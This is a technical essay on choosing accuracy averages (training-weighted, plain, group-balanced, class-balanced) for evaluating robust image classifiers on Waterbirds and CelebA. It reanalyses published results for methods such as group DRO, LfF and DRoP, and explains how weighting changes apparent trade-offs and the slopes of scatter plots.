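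Cheng and colleagues estimated each classifier's AUC on the new images, which is the probability that a random waterbird gets a higher score than a random landbird. For the classifier that ignored the shift, the estimate was 0.932 but the true value was 0.786, so a user who didn't expect the shift would overestimate how well it worked. Their adapted classifier raised plain accuracy from 73.8% to 90.7%, close to the 93.6% of a classifier fitted with the new population's labels. Plain accuracy on the new images is the natural measure of success here because the whole purpose of the adaptation is to classify them correctly.

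This defence depends on which photographs the user expects to classify. If they will resemble the training set, the training-weighted average is the better estimate of accuracy. If backgrounds will vary but waterbirds will be much more common than in the test set, where they make up 22% of the images, plain accuracy gives landbirds too much weight.

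## The case for giving every group or every class equal weight

Weights taken from the training set or the test set depend on how many images of each kind someone collected. One can argue that these counts shouldn't matter and that no group should count for less because it is rare. On this view, failing on blond men is equally serious whether the dataset has 180 of them or 18,000. The group-balanced average gives equal weight to each of the four groups, and the class-balanced average gives equal weight to each of the two classes.

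### "Unbiased accuracy"

Debiasing researchers, who try to stop networks from using misleading cues, call the group-balanced average "unbiased accuracy". Nam, Cha and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Failure*, measure it on an evaluation set with the same number of images for every combination of label and spurious attribute. Their method, LfF, trains two networks together. It pushes the first towards the misleading cue and trains the second with more weight on the images that are hard for the first.

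One of their datasets is Colored MNIST, where each of the ten handwritten digits usually appears in its own colour. With ten colours, only 10% of the images in an unbiased test set have the matching colour, so a network that relies only on colour scores 10%. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026) still uses a test set with 10% matching images for BiasedMNIST, a similar dataset with coloured backgrounds.

Nam and colleagues couldn't recolour the CelebA portraits, so they measured accuracy separately on the four combinations of hair colour and gender and took the mean. They tested on the official validation images, which include 182 blond men, compared with 180 in the official test set. They did the same for recognising heavy makeup, with gender as the cue. They also report accuracy on the combinations where gender is a misleading cue, such as blond men and non-blond women. The last column below can be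 calculated from the other two, because the group-balanced average is halfway between them.

| Task | Method | Group-balanced | Cue misleads | Cue helps (calculated) |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Blond hair | ERM | 70.3 | 52.5 | 88.0 |
| | LfF | 84.2 | 81.2 | 87.2 |
| | Group DRO | 85.4 | 83.4 | 87.5 |
| Heavy makeup | ERM | 62.0 | 33.8 | 90.3 |
| | LfF | 66.2 | 45.5 | 86.9 |
| | Group DRO | 64.9 | 50.2 | 79.5 |

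On hair colour, both robust methods gain about 30 points where gender is a misleading cue and lose less than one point elsewhere. On makeup, group DRO gains the most where gender is misleading but loses almost 11 points where it is helpful, and its average is lower than LfF's. An equally weighted average counts both the gain and the loss in full. Worst-group accuracy would not reflect the loss, and plain accuracy would mostly reflect the large groups.

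SubpopBench's "adjusted accuracy" and D3M's "balanced accuracy" are both the unweighted mean of the group accuracies. The "average group accuracy" in *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) is a different quantity, despite its name. It is above 90% for every method on CelebA, including ERM. But ERM is right on 45% of blond men, so its unweighted mean over the four groups can't exceed 86.25%, even with perfect accuracy on the other three.

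Recent papers treat average accuracy differently. *HSFM* (2026) uses a reduced version of CelebA with 100 test images from each group, so plain accuracy equals the group-balanced average. In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) contrast the 180 blond men in the standard test set with its 9,767 non-blond women and call overall accuracy "an unreliable metric", but they measure their improvement by worst-group accuracy. *Let Samples Speak* (2025) reports an "i.i.d." accuracy (accuracy on data like the training set) alongside worst-group accuracy.

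### Equal groups and equal classes

Within a class, the group-balanced average gives each group half the weight, while the class-balanced average weights the groups by their test images. Let $q_c$ be the first group's share of the test images in class $c$, and let $a_{c1}$ and $a_{c2}$ be the accuracies on the two groups. Then

$$A_{\text{class}}-A_{\text{group}}=\tfrac12\sum_c\left(q_c-\tfrac12\right)(a_{c1}-a_{c2}).$$

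The two averages are equal for every classifier exactly when each class is split evenly. This is true of the Waterbirds test set, where every $q_c$ is one half.

The group-balanced and class-balanced averages are equal on the Waterbirds test images, but they would differ on held-out training images. The ERM network from *Just Train Twice* has a group-balanced average of 85.4%. If each class kept the 95% share of matching backgrounds that it has in training, the same four group accuracies would give a class-balanced average of 96.6%.

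On CelebA, women are 56.4% of the non-blond test images and 93.2% of the blond ones, and the formula becomes

$$A_{\text{class}}-A_{\text{group}}=0.216\,(a_{\text{blond women}}-a_{\text{blond men}})+0.032\,(a_{\text{non-blond women}}-a_{\text{non-blond men}}).$$

Nearly all of the difference comes from the gap between blond women and blond men. If a classifier's accuracy on blond men fell from 90% to 45%, the group-balanced average would fall by 11.3 points, the class-balanced average by 1.5, and plain accuracy by 0.4.

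Published results can show how large the difference is in practice. Jain and colleagues report a group-balanced average of 82.59% for ERM on the hair-colour task and 45.86% on its worst group, presumably blond men. The other three groups must then average 94.8%. None of the three can exceed 100%, so none can be below 84.5%, and this puts limits on the other averages:

| Average for the same ERM network | Accuracy (%) |
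|---|---:|
| Group-balanced (reported) | 82.6 |
| Class-balanced | 90.9 to 94.8 |
| Plain test accuracy | 91.9 to 97.6 |
| Training-weighted | 92.7 to 97.4 |

The class-balanced average is therefore at least 8 points above the group-balanced one, and may well be closer to plain accuracy. Anyone who balances the classes, thinking this balances the groups, will greatly overestimate this network's group-balanced average.

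The two averages also differ in the shortcuts they expose. Here are two rules that ignore hair altogether:

| Rule on CelebA | Training-weighted | Plain | Group-balanced | Class-balanced |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| "Non-blond" for everyone | 85.1 | 86.7 | 50 | 50 |
| "Blond" for women, "non-blond" for men | 55.1 | 50.2 | 50 | 68.4 |

Only the group-balanced average gives both rules 50%. It gives 50% to any rule based on gender alone, because such a rule gives everyone of the same gender the same answer, and so is right on one of that gender's two groups and wrong on the other. A score above 50% therefore requires some information from the portrait besides gender. The class-balanced average guarantees 50% only for rules that give everyone the same answer.

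### Comparisons across different amounts of skew

Fixed weights matter most when researchers vary the skew on purpose. Nam and colleagues trained ordinary networks on versions of Colored MNIST in which 95% to 99.5% of the digits had the colour matched to their class. The last column below shows their results weighted by each version's training proportions.

| Matching colours in training (%) | Unbiased accuracy (%) | Training-weighted average (%, calculated) |
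|---:|---:|---:|
| 95.0 | 77.6 | 98.5 |
| 98.0 | 62.3 | 98.9 |
| 99.0 | 50.3 | 99.4 |
| 99.5 | 35.3 | 99.6 |

The networks relied increasingly on colour, and unbiased accuracy fell by 42 points, but the training-weighted average rose. Both columns are correct. A network that relies on colour makes fewer mistakes on data where colour nearly always matches the label. But a researcher who wants to measure how skew affects the network needs weights that stay the same from row to row.

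Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, point out that average accuracy over all samples overestimates how well a network generalises when the test data contain the same spurious correlation as the training data. *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing* (2022) uses one test set like the training data and another without the correlation, and treats the gap in accuracy between them as a sign of how much a network relies on the correlation. On that reading, the equal-weight average is most informative when reported with an in-distribution average.

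### When nobody has labelled the attribute

The group-balanced average requires a spurious-attribute label for every test image. Idrissi and colleagues call labelling attributes for all examples a "costly human endeavour", and sometimes nobody knows which attribute to label. The class-balanced average needs only the class labels, which every test set has.

Yang and colleagues found that choosing networks by their worst-class accuracy on validation images (the lower of the two class accuracies) worked well even without any group information. This shows that per-class results contain useful information that a single overall accuracy leaves out. It isn't direct evidence for the class-balanced average, which is the mean of the two class accuracies.

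Weighting classes equally is a weak substitute for weighting groups equally when one group dominates its class. Hill and colleagues point out that balancing the classes in retraining data often leaves the groups within each class unbalanced. Test scores have the same problem. Women make up 93% of the blond test images in CelebA, so accuracy on blond people is mostly accuracy on blond women.

### The answer depends on how the groups are drawn

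Giving every group equal weight sounds neutral, but somebody has to decide what the groups are. *Learning Stable Classifiers by Transferring Unstable Features* (2021) shows how much this can matter. Its ERM classifier learned to recognise blond hair from CelebA portraits without the label "young". The "average-group accuracy" was 75.7% with groups defined by gender, 88.7% with groups defined by whether the person has a fringe, and 92.5% with groups defined by baldness. (Very few portraits can show somebody both bald and blond, so the last figure may rest on a handful of images.)

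In principle, redrawing the groups can greatly change a classifier's score. Jain and colleagues observe that for any imperfect classifier, some assignment of group labels makes worst-group accuracy zero. The choice of groups can also change the group-balanced average. Suppose a classifier is right on 95% of each class, and each class is split into two groups, one of which contains a single image. If the classifier gets that image wrong in each class, the group-balanced average is about 47.5%. If it gets both images right, the average is about 97.5%. Plain accuracy and the class-balanced average are 95% in both cases.

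Nobody draws groups like that, and the groups on these two benchmarks were fixed long before anyone trained the networks being compared. This answers the objection well enough for ranking methods on CelebA with gender as the attribute. But it doesn't justify calling 82.6% the network's accuracy "without bias", because the network may also depend on age or lighting, which equal weights for men and women don't correct for.

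### No population has these proportions

A group-balanced average on CelebA describes a population in which half of all men are blond, whereas 2.3% of the men in the test set are. Anyone predicting how many mistakes a model will make on real portraits should weight the groups by their real proportions.

Defenders can reply that the average summarises four separate results and was never a forecast. There is also a mathematical reason to choose equal weights when the future mixture is completely unknown. Suppose we report an average with weights $w$, and the classifier then meets some other mixture of the same groups. The error is largest when every new image comes from one group, and it can be as large as

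$$\left(1-\min_g w_g\right)\left(\max_g a_g-\min_g a_g\right).$$

Equal weights make the first factor as small as possible, at 0.75, compared with 0.99 under CelebA's training or test proportions. This advantage is modest, because Jain and colleagues' ERM network would still score 37 points below its group-balanced average on a population made up entirely of its worst group. Users also rarely know nothing about the population they will face. A user who knows that blond men will be uncommon, for example, has no reason to prepare for a population made up entirely of them.

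### A quarter of the score on 180 portraits

The most practical problem with the group-balanced average on CelebA is noise. ERM's accuracy on the 180 blond men is 48%, with a standard error of 3.7 points. Because this group has a quarter of the weight, it alone contributes 0.93 points to the standard error of the average, and one blond man affects the average as much as 54 non-blond women. If the classifier is right on about 95% of each of the other groups, the other 19,782 images raise the standard error only to 0.94 points. It would be about 0.26 points for the class-balanced average and 0.16 for plain accuracy.

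Repeating the training doesn't remove this error. Nam and colleagues averaged three runs, and the margins they print for hair colour are about half a point or less. But every run used the same 182 blond men. Depending on how LfF's mistakes are divided between blond men and non-blond women, those men alone contribute roughly 0.7 to 0.9 points of standard error to its 84.2%. Group DRO's lead of 1.2 points over LfF is therefore weak evidence that it would also win on a fresh set of portraits. (Testing both methods on the same images cancels some of the noise, by an amount that the published figures don't reveal.)

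Weighting the group accuracies on the full test set and balancing the test set by removing images both give every group equal weight, but weighting gives a more precise estimate. With 100 images per group, as in *HSFM*'s version of CelebA, the standard error at the same accuracies would be 1.6 points, because the smaller set drops 80 blond men and thousands of other portraits.

Worst-group accuracy is even noisier, yet researchers report it anyway. When blond men are the worst group, it rests entirely on those 180 portraits and has the full 3.7 points of standard error. Noise is more a reason to report standard errors and distrust one-point differences than to avoid equal weights. It is a bigger problem when researchers use the score to choose a network's settings, because they compare many networks on the same few images and may pick one that scored well by chance. Delzer and Bender deliberately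 used small, heavily skewed validation sets and found that the shortage of minority images made such choices unreliable.

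## Whether robust training costs average accuracy

Sagawa and colleagues concluded that group DRO improves worst-group accuracy "at a small cost in average accuracy" if strong regularisation keeps the network from fitting its training images perfectly. Their Waterbirds average weights each group by its share of the training set. With other weights, the same networks can show a gain in average accuracy instead of a loss.

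### The break-even condition

Robust training on Waterbirds usually raises accuracy on the minority groups and lowers it on the majority groups. Let $w_{\min}$ be the combined weight of the two minority groups and $w_{\text{maj}}=1-w_{\min}$ that of the two majority groups. If minority accuracy rises by $u$ points and majority accuracy falls by $d$ points, the average changes by

$$\Delta A = w_{\min}\,u - w_{\text{maj}}\,d,\qquad\text{which is positive exactly when}\qquad \frac{u}{d}>\frac{w_{\text{maj}}}{w_{\min}}.$$

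The ratio on the right is 19 for the training-weighted average and 1 for the other three. When $u/d$ is between 1 and 19, the training-weighted average falls while plain accuracy rises.

The two minority groups rarely improve by the same amount, so $u$ and $d$ are weighted averages over two groups. Training weights and plain weights give almost the same $u$ and $d$, because landbirds make up 77% or 78% of each pair under both weightings. The group-balanced average counts landbirds and waterbirds equally, so its $u$ and $d$ can differ.

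With training weights, even perfect accuracy on the minority groups can offset only a small loss elsewhere. The ERM network from *Just Train Twice* classifies about 73% of mismatched images correctly, so a robust method can gain at most about 27 points there. A method that loses more than 1.4 points on matching images must therefore have a lower training-weighted average than this network, even if it classifies every mismatched image correctly.

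Here is an invented pair of classifiers, with A relying on the background much more than B:

| | Model A | Model B | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Landbirds on land | 99.5 | 93.5 | −6.0 |
| Landbirds on water | 75.0 | 92.0 | +17.0 |
| Waterbirds on land | 64.0 | 91.5 | +27.5 |
| Waterbirds on water | 96.0 | 93.5 | −2.5 |
| *Training-weighted average* | *97.4* | *93.4* | *−4.0* |
| *Plain test accuracy* | *85.6* | *92.7* | *+7.1* |
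| *Group-balanced average* | *83.6* | *92.6* | *+9.0* |

B gains about 19 points on mismatched images and loses about 5 on matching ones, so the gain is 3.7 times the loss. Two papers comparing these same classifiers could both correctly report the effect of robust training, one finding that it lowered average accuracy by four points and the other that it raised it by seven.

The condition also implies that A and B have the same average accuracy when the share of matching images is $u/(u+d)$, about 79% here. Below that share, B has the higher average. Someone who expects 95% of backgrounds to match should prefer A, and someone who expects 70% should prefer B.

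### Group DRO and ERM on Waterbirds

In their main comparison, Sagawa and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks with ERM, group DRO and upweighting, which draws training images from each group with equal probability. For each method, they searched over penalty strengths and training lengths and kept the network with the best worst-group accuracy on the validation images. The first two columns below are their results, and the last two are calculated limits on what the other averages could be.

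| Method | Average (training-weighted) | Worst group | Plain accuracy (limits) | Group-balanced (limits) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ERM | 97.0 | 63.7 | 81.2 to 94.7 | 80.5 to 90.0 |
| Upweighting | 95.1 | 88.0 | 91.7 to 97.5 | 90.4 to 96.2 |
| Group DRO | 93.5 | 91.4 | 92.5 to 96.6 | 92.1 to 96.3 |

The limits come from asking how the mistakes could be spread over the groups. ERM's training-weighted error is 3.0 points, and its mistakes on waterbirds on land account for 0.4 of them. The other 2.6 must come from the remaining groups, none of which can be worse than 63.7%. (The calculation takes the worst group to be one of the waterbird groups for all three methods, because the printed standard deviations fit a group of 642 images.)

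Group DRO has a higher group-balanced average than ERM on these test images. ERM would average only 90.9% even with perfect accuracy on its other three groups, while group DRO averages at least 91.4% because none of its groups is below that.

The possible ranges of plain accuracy for ERM and group DRO overlap, so a gain from group DRO is very likely but not certain. ERM could match group DRO only if it classified at least 94% of landbirds on water correctly. The ERM network from *Just Train Twice* classified 73.3% of them correctly. At that rate, the ERM network here would have a plain accuracy of about 85%, at least 7 points below group DRO.

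The cost can also disappear without any change of weights. Sagawa and colleagues report several other pairs of networks on Waterbirds, all with training-weighted averages:

| Training | ERM, average | ERM, worst group | Group DRO, average | Group DRO, worst group |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary settings | 97.3 | 60.0 | 97.4 | 76.9 |
| Strong penalty | 95.7 | 21.3 | 96.6 | 84.6 |
| One pass through the data | 93.8 | 6.7 | 93.2 | 86.0 |

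Under ordinary settings, group DRO improved on ERM's worst-group accuracy by 17 points without lowering average accuracy. Under the strong penalty, group DRO had higher worst-group and average accuracy than ERM, although its average was 0.7 points below what ERM reached under ordinary settings.

Average accuracy fell more when the researchers added a term to each group's training loss that is larger for smaller groups. They added it because models tend to do much worse on new images from small groups than on the training images from those groups. This "group adjustment" raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy from 96.6% to 93.7%. Most of the worst-group improvement over ERM came before this step, with little or no loss of average accuracy.

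### Results that report plain accuracy

In the SubpopBench results of Yang and colleagues, group DRO beats ERM on Waterbirds in both plain accuracy and group-balanced average accuracy. The table gives means and standard deviations over three training runs.

| Method | Plain accuracy | Worst group | Group-balanced |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ERM | 84.1 ± 1.7 | 69.1 ± 4.7 | 83.1 ± 2.0 |
| Group DRO | 88.8 ± 1.8 | 78.6 ± 1.0 | 88.5 ± 0.8 |

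The difference between this gain of 4.7 points and the earlier loss of 3.5 can't be attributed entirely to the weights, because the networks differ too. Yang and colleagues tried 16 random settings per method, varying the learning rate, the batch size and any settings specific to the method, but their search did not include the penalty strength, which mattered so much in the 2019 experiments. That may be why their group DRO reached only 78.6% on the worst group, compared with 91.4% in 2019. They also chose the networks in this table by worst-group accuracy on the test set, as a best case for each method.

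ERM may simply have done badly in SubpopBench. All 18 other methods in the table beat it on both plain and worst-group accuracy. They include focal loss, which gives less weight to examples the network already classifies well and wasn't designed for spurious attributes. Roder and Schweighofer's ERM network had a plain accuracy of 93.6%, higher than any method in the table.

The published figures also don't show whether group DRO would have lost average accuracy on this benchmark if groups were weighted by their share of the training set. That depends mostly on accuracy for landbirds on land, which have 73% of the weight, and the table doesn't separate them from landbirds on water.

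The 2022 paper *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* also counts every test image equally. It studies training sets in which only about a tenth of the images have group labels. Its own method, Worst-off DRO, assigns the unlabelled images to groups in the way that makes the training loss highest, within limits set by the estimated group sizes, and trains against that assignment. The results on both datasets, averaged over three runs, were:

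| Method | Waterbirds, minority group | Waterbirds, all images | CelebA, minority group | CelebA, all images |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Group DRO, labelled tenth only | 44 | 81 | 40 | 95 |
| ERM | 60 | 87 | 45 | 95 |
| Unsupervised DRO | 65 | 88 | 39 | 96 |
| Worst-off DRO | 65 | 89 | 49 | 95 |
| Group DRO, all group labels | 83 | 92 | 80 | 94 |

In the Waterbirds columns, overall accuracy rises with minority accuracy across the five rows, so they don't show the "mild tradeoff" between the two that the paper describes. On CelebA, fully labelled group DRO gained 35 points over ERM on the minority group and lost one point overall.

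Two features of the experiment make the Waterbirds pattern look clearer than it might otherwise. The network in the first row was trained on only 508 images, which would lower both measures whatever the method. The chosen setting had the best minority accuracy among the five with the best overall accuracy, so the selection excluded settings that gained robustness by losing a lot of overall accuracy.

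### The same networks under both averages

Comparisons between papers can't separate the effect of the weights from the effect of training. *DRoP* (Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe, 2024) avoids this problem by plotting the accuracy of the same Waterbirds networks twice, once with training weights and once as plain accuracy.

DRoP is a method for data pruning, which removes part of a training set so that training takes less compute. It first trains a preliminary network on the full set and measures its accuracy on held-out images. It then keeps a fraction of each group proportional to the network's error rate on that group, and chooses at random which images to drop. If this would require more images than a group has, DRoP keeps the whole group and keeps more images from the other groups to make up the difference.

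The rule mostly removes images from the majority groups. If DRoP cut the 4,795 training images to a tenth, using a preliminary network with the same four group accuracies as the ERM network in *Just Train Twice*, it would keep all 240 mismatched images, about 147 of the 1,057 waterbirds on water, and only about 92 of the 3,498 landbirds on land. Landbirds on land would still have 73% of the weight in the training-weighted average, because the weights come from the original training set, not the pruned one.

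Vysogorets and colleagues use training weights in their main results to match Sagawa's team. With these weights, average accuracy falls sharply once DRoP keeps 40% of the images or fewer. They attribute the fall to the weighting, because the pruned sets favour groups that have little weight in the average. In an appendix they use plain accuracy instead and find that DRoP with random selection "remains strong relative to other methods".

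That claim only compares DRoP with other pruning methods. Plain accuracy may still fall as the training set shrinks, and a network trained on 480 images may well be worse on every group than one trained on ten times as many. But both plots show the same networks, so training and tuning can't explain why DRoP looks weak in one and strong in the other.

### What remains once the average is fixed

The most robust networks do have lower average accuracy when groups are weighted by their training set proportions. In the main 2019 comparison, group DRO would misclassify 6.5 of every hundred new images drawn in those proportions, compared with 3.0 for ERM. The standard deviations of the two averages are 0.3 and 0.2 points, so chance in the selection of test images can't explain the 3.5-point gap. Someone who expects images in those proportions would more than double the error rate by choosing group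 DRO, in exchange for protection against a change in backgrounds.

When measured by plain accuracy, robust methods show no such loss relative to ERM in the published Waterbirds comparisons, but there can still be a smaller trade-off between robust methods. MMD, which trains a network to represent images from different groups in statistically similar ways, has the highest plain accuracy in SubpopBench, at 93.0%, and a worst-group accuracy of 83.9%. DFR has 92.3% and 91.0%, so choosing it over MMD lowers plain accuracy by 0.7 points and raises worst-group accuracy by about 7 points.

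### CelebA, where only balancing changes the answer

On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues found that group DRO lowered average accuracy from 94.9% to 92.9% and raised worst-group accuracy from 47.8% to 88.9%. Upweighting also averaged 92.9%, with a worst-group accuracy of 83.3%. The training-weighted and plain averages differ little on this dataset because their weights are nearly the same.

The break-even condition makes the same point. Suppose a method helps only blond men and lowers accuracy on each of the other three groups by the same amount. The gain must then exceed the loss by this factor for the average to rise:

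| Average on CelebA | Weight on blond men (%) | Break-even ratio |
|---|---:|---:|
| Training-weighted | 0.85 | 116 |
| Plain test accuracy | 0.90 | 110 |
| Class-balanced | 3.4 | 29 |
| Group-balanced | 25 | 3 |

The first two averages move in opposite directions only if a method's ratio is between 110 and 116. If the ratio is between 3 and 110, both fall while the group-balanced average rises. This happens in the 2019 results. ERM's group-balanced average is at most 87.0%, because its worst group is at 47.8%, while group DRO's is at least 88.9%.

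Yang and colleagues print three of the four averages for their CelebA networks, and the fourth can be estimated from them:

| Average | ERM | Group DRO | Change |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Training-weighted (estimated) | 95.0 | 91.5 | −3.5 |
| Plain test accuracy | 95.1 | 91.4 | −3.7 |
| Class-balanced | 93.4 | 93.3 | −0.1 |
| Group-balanced | 86.9 | 92.6 | +5.7 |

Other methods show the same pattern as group DRO. Ten methods in the same table have a worst-group accuracy above 80%. Compared with ERM, all ten score 1.5 to 3.9 points lower on plain accuracy and 4.2 to 5.7 points higher on the group-balanced average. On the class-balanced average, all ten are within 0.6 points of ERM.

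The class-balanced figures also help explain the loss in plain accuracy. Plain and class-balanced accuracy weight the same two class accuracies differently, so the accuracy on each class can be calculated from them. Accuracy on non-blond people fell from about 95.7% under ERM to 90.7% under group DRO, while accuracy on blond people rose from about 91.1% to 95.9%. Group DRO misclassified about 130 fewer portraits of blond people than ERM did, but about 870 more portraits of non-blond people. This agrees with the precision figures in the same table, where the share of "blond" answers that were correct fell from 76.4% to 61.5%.

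Some of this loss of accuracy probably has little to do with gender. Only 15% of the training portraits show blond people, and robust methods usually give them more influence, which makes a network more likely to predict "blond". In a separate comparison, Yang and colleagues gave the methods no gender labels for the training images. ReWeight, which gave more weight to images from the rarer class, had a plain accuracy of 92.0%, against 95.0% for ERM. Balancing the two hair colours was therefore enough to lower plain accuracy by 3 points. It also raised worst-group accuracy from 57.6% to 81.5%.

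Group DRO also doesn't seem much worse than ERM at telling blond from non-blond hair. In the comparison with gender labels, its AUC was 98.1%, against 98.4% for ERM. AUC depends only on how a network ranks the portraits, not on the cutoff score for answering "blond", so most of the lost plain accuracy may come from group DRO's cutoff. Raising it would probably recover some of that accuracy, but the network would then miss more blond people, including blond men.

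## How the choice changes scatter plots of worst-group against average accuracy

Researchers often compare many models in a scatter plot, with each model's average accuracy on the horizontal axis and its worst-group accuracy on the vertical axis. If the points rise to the right, readers tend to conclude that improving a model overall also helps its weakest group. If the points fall, readers conclude that making a model more robust lowers its average accuracy. On Waterbirds, the points for the same models can rise or fall depending on which average is plotted.

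Much of the interest in such plots comes from *Accuracy on the Line*, a study of distribution shift. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and compared each model's in-distribution accuracy with its accuracy on data from a different source. For many pairs of datasets, the points lay almost exactly on a straight line. The fit was best after a probit transform of both axes, which replaces an accuracy $a$ with $\Phi^{-1}(a)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so the step from 97% to 98% is about as long as the step from 50% to 57%.

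One of their plots, for the satellite images in FMoW-WILDS, shows worst-group accuracy. Its vertical axis is accuracy on the region of the world where the model does worst, and a line fits the 162 models with an $R^2$ of 0.984. The horizontal axis uses images from 2002 to 2013 and the vertical axis uses images from 2016 to 2018, so the two axes share no images. The pattern doesn't hold on Camelyon17-WILDS, a set of tissue images from several hospitals, where models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% on a new hospital.

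On Waterbirds, a worst-group plot makes the same kind of comparison, between accuracy on the training distribution and accuracy under a shift, only if the horizontal axis is the training-weighted average. With plain accuracy or a balanced average, both axes measure performance under a shift, and a rising line would show only that models that do well on one shifted mixture of groups also do well on another. On CelebA, plain accuracy can also be used as the horizontal axis.

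### How the weights set the slope

Suppose group $k$ is the worst group for two models. Between them, its accuracy changes by $\Delta a_k$ and the other accuracies change by $\Delta a_g$. The line through the two points has slope

$$\frac{\Delta a_k}{w_k\,\Delta a_k+\sum_{g\ne k}w_g\,\Delta a_g}.$$

If only the worst group changes, this is $1/w_k$. The slope then depends entirely on the group's weight:

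| Only group that changes | Training-weighted | Plain | Group-balanced | Class-balanced |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Waterbirds on land | 86 | 9.0 | 4 | 4 |
| Landbirds on water | 26 | 2.6 | 4 | 4 |
| Blond men | 117 | 111 | 4 | 30 |
| Non-blond women | 2.3 | 2.0 | 4 | 3.5 |

Average accuracy rises every time the worst group improves, but a slope of 86 looks vertical on any ordinary plot, so a reader might think average and worst-group accuracy are unrelated.

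When accuracy on the other groups changes as well, the slope can be negative. Compared with model A from the previous section, model B loses some accuracy on matching backgrounds but gains more on mismatched ones. The slope between them is about −7 with training weights, +3.9 with plain accuracy and +3.1 with group balancing. Probit axes preserve the order of the accuracies, so the signs still differ, with a slope of about −2.4 for training weights and +2.6 for plain accuracy.

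### A correlation built into the axes

The average includes the worst group, so part of what the vertical axis measures is also on the horizontal axis. Across a collection of models with the same worst group $k$,

$$\mathrm{Cov}(A,a_k)=w_k\,\mathrm{Var}(a_k)+\sum_{g\ne k}w_g\,\mathrm{Cov}(a_g,a_k).$$

The final sum reflects real links between the groups. The term before it is positive whenever the models differ in worst-group accuracy, even without such links.

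To see how large this effect can be, suppose the four accuracies vary independently from model to model. On Waterbirds, let the standard deviation be 10 points for waterbirds on land, which are always the worst group, 5 points for landbirds on water, and 1 point for each majority group. On CelebA, let it be 10 points for blond men, again always the worst group, and 1 point for each other group. The correlations between average and worst-group accuracy are then:

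| Invented collection of models | Training-weighted | Plain | Group-balanced | Class-balanced |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Waterbirds | 0.15 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| CelebA | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

Here, a model's accuracy on blond men does not help predict its accuracy on any other group, even though a correlation of 0.99 would look like evidence that the groups' accuracies are related.

Chance variation between training runs has the same effect. If one run does 4 percentage points better on blond men and no differently elsewhere, its point on a group-balanced plot moves up by 4 and right by 1, along a line of slope 4, so this noise can easily be mistaken for a trend. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020), which uses the training-weighted average for Waterbirds, reports worst-group error averaged over the last ten passes through the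 training data because the error could be unstable between passes.

Equal weights have such a strong effect here because there are only four groups, so the worst group has 25% of the weight in the average. In CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs with 100 equally common classes, the worst class has only 1%. Vysogorets and colleagues found that Dynamic Uncertainty, an existing rule for pruning training data, was arguably the best on CIFAR-100 by average accuracy with one type of network, but failed badly on worst-class accuracy. It removed entire classes when it cut the training set to a tenth.

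### When another group becomes the worst

The worst group can differ between models in the same plot. Suppose a series of Waterbirds models starts with 60% accuracy on waterbirds on land and 80% on landbirds on water, and accuracy on the majority groups stays fixed. Accuracy on waterbirds on land then rises to 90%. Until it reaches 80%, worst-group accuracy rises with it, and plain accuracy gains 2.2 points. After that, landbirds on water are the worst group, so worst-group accuracy stays at 80% while plain accuracy gains another 1.1 points. If accuracy on landbirds on water then rises to 90%, both measures rise again, but worst-group accuracy gains only 2.6 points per point of plain accuracy, compared with 9 at the start.

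The plot therefore has a steep section, a flat one and a moderately steep one, even though every change was a simple improvement. With group balancing, the steep and moderate sections would both have a slope of 4, but the flat one would remain. Such a switch is plausible on Waterbirds, because the ERM network in *Just Train Twice* has accuracies less than a point apart on the two minority groups.

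The worst group also seems to change between methods on CelebA. Yang and colleagues' averages for group DRO imply an accuracy of about 93% on blond men, but its worst-group accuracy is 89.0%. Its worst group was therefore probably one of the non-blond groups in most runs, whereas ERM's, at 62.6%, was almost certainly blond men. If the worst group changes from blond men to non-blond women, the slope from improving only the worst group drops from 111 to 2 on a plot with plain accuracy. A single straight line through ERM and the most robust methods would hide this change in slope.

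### Plotting one group against another

A plot of minority-group accuracy against majority-group accuracy avoids the overlap, because no test image counts on both axes. It also doesn't depend on how an average weights the two sets of groups. If the vertical axis shows worst-group accuracy instead, the axes share images only when the worst group is a majority group. Plotting accuracy on a fixed group, such as blond men, against accuracy on the other three avoids this overlap.

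Such a plot also shows which trends depend on the choice of average. Suppose minority accuracy changes by $\beta$ points for each point of majority accuracy. Against an average that gives the minority groups a combined weight $w_{\min}$, the slope is

$$\frac{\beta}{(1-w_{\min})+w_{\min}\,\beta}.$$

If $\beta$ is positive, the plot slopes upward with any weights. If models gain 4 points on the minority groups for each point they lose on the majority groups, $\beta$ is −4. On Waterbirds, the slope is then about −5.3 with training weights, where $w_{\min}$ is 5%, and about +2.7 with plain accuracy, where $w_{\min}$ is 50%. The choice of average can therefore change the sign of the slope only when models trade accuracy on some groups for accuracy on others.

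In *Accuracy on the Curve*, Liang, Mao and colleagues (2023) studied this relationship on a larger scale, training 500 ERM models on each of six datasets, with one model for each combination of five architectures, five learning rates, five batch sizes and four training lengths. On the three datasets with a spurious correlation, including a version of Waterbirds, majority and minority accuracy formed a pronounced curve, which they call a "moon shape". Along part of such a curve, minority accuracy falls as majority accuracy rises, and along another part both rise together. The curve did not straighten on probit axes. On the other three datasets, where some images were rare but there was no spurious correlation, the relationship was linear on these axes.

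To test the cause, they varied the strength of the correlation in a subset of CIFAR-10, another collection of small photographs. They kept the same number of training images, the same class sizes and the same number of images with each value of the spurious attribute. Stronger correlations gave more strongly curved plots. They also point out that models don't have to fall on a curve, because choosing between two models at random for each image can give any point on the straight line between them.

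Liang and colleagues also plot accuracy under a shift against in-distribution accuracy, using these definitions:

$$\text{in-distribution}=0.9\,a_{\text{maj}}+0.1\,a_{\text{min}},\qquad \text{shifted}=0.5\,a_{\text{maj}}+0.5\,a_{\text{min}}.$$

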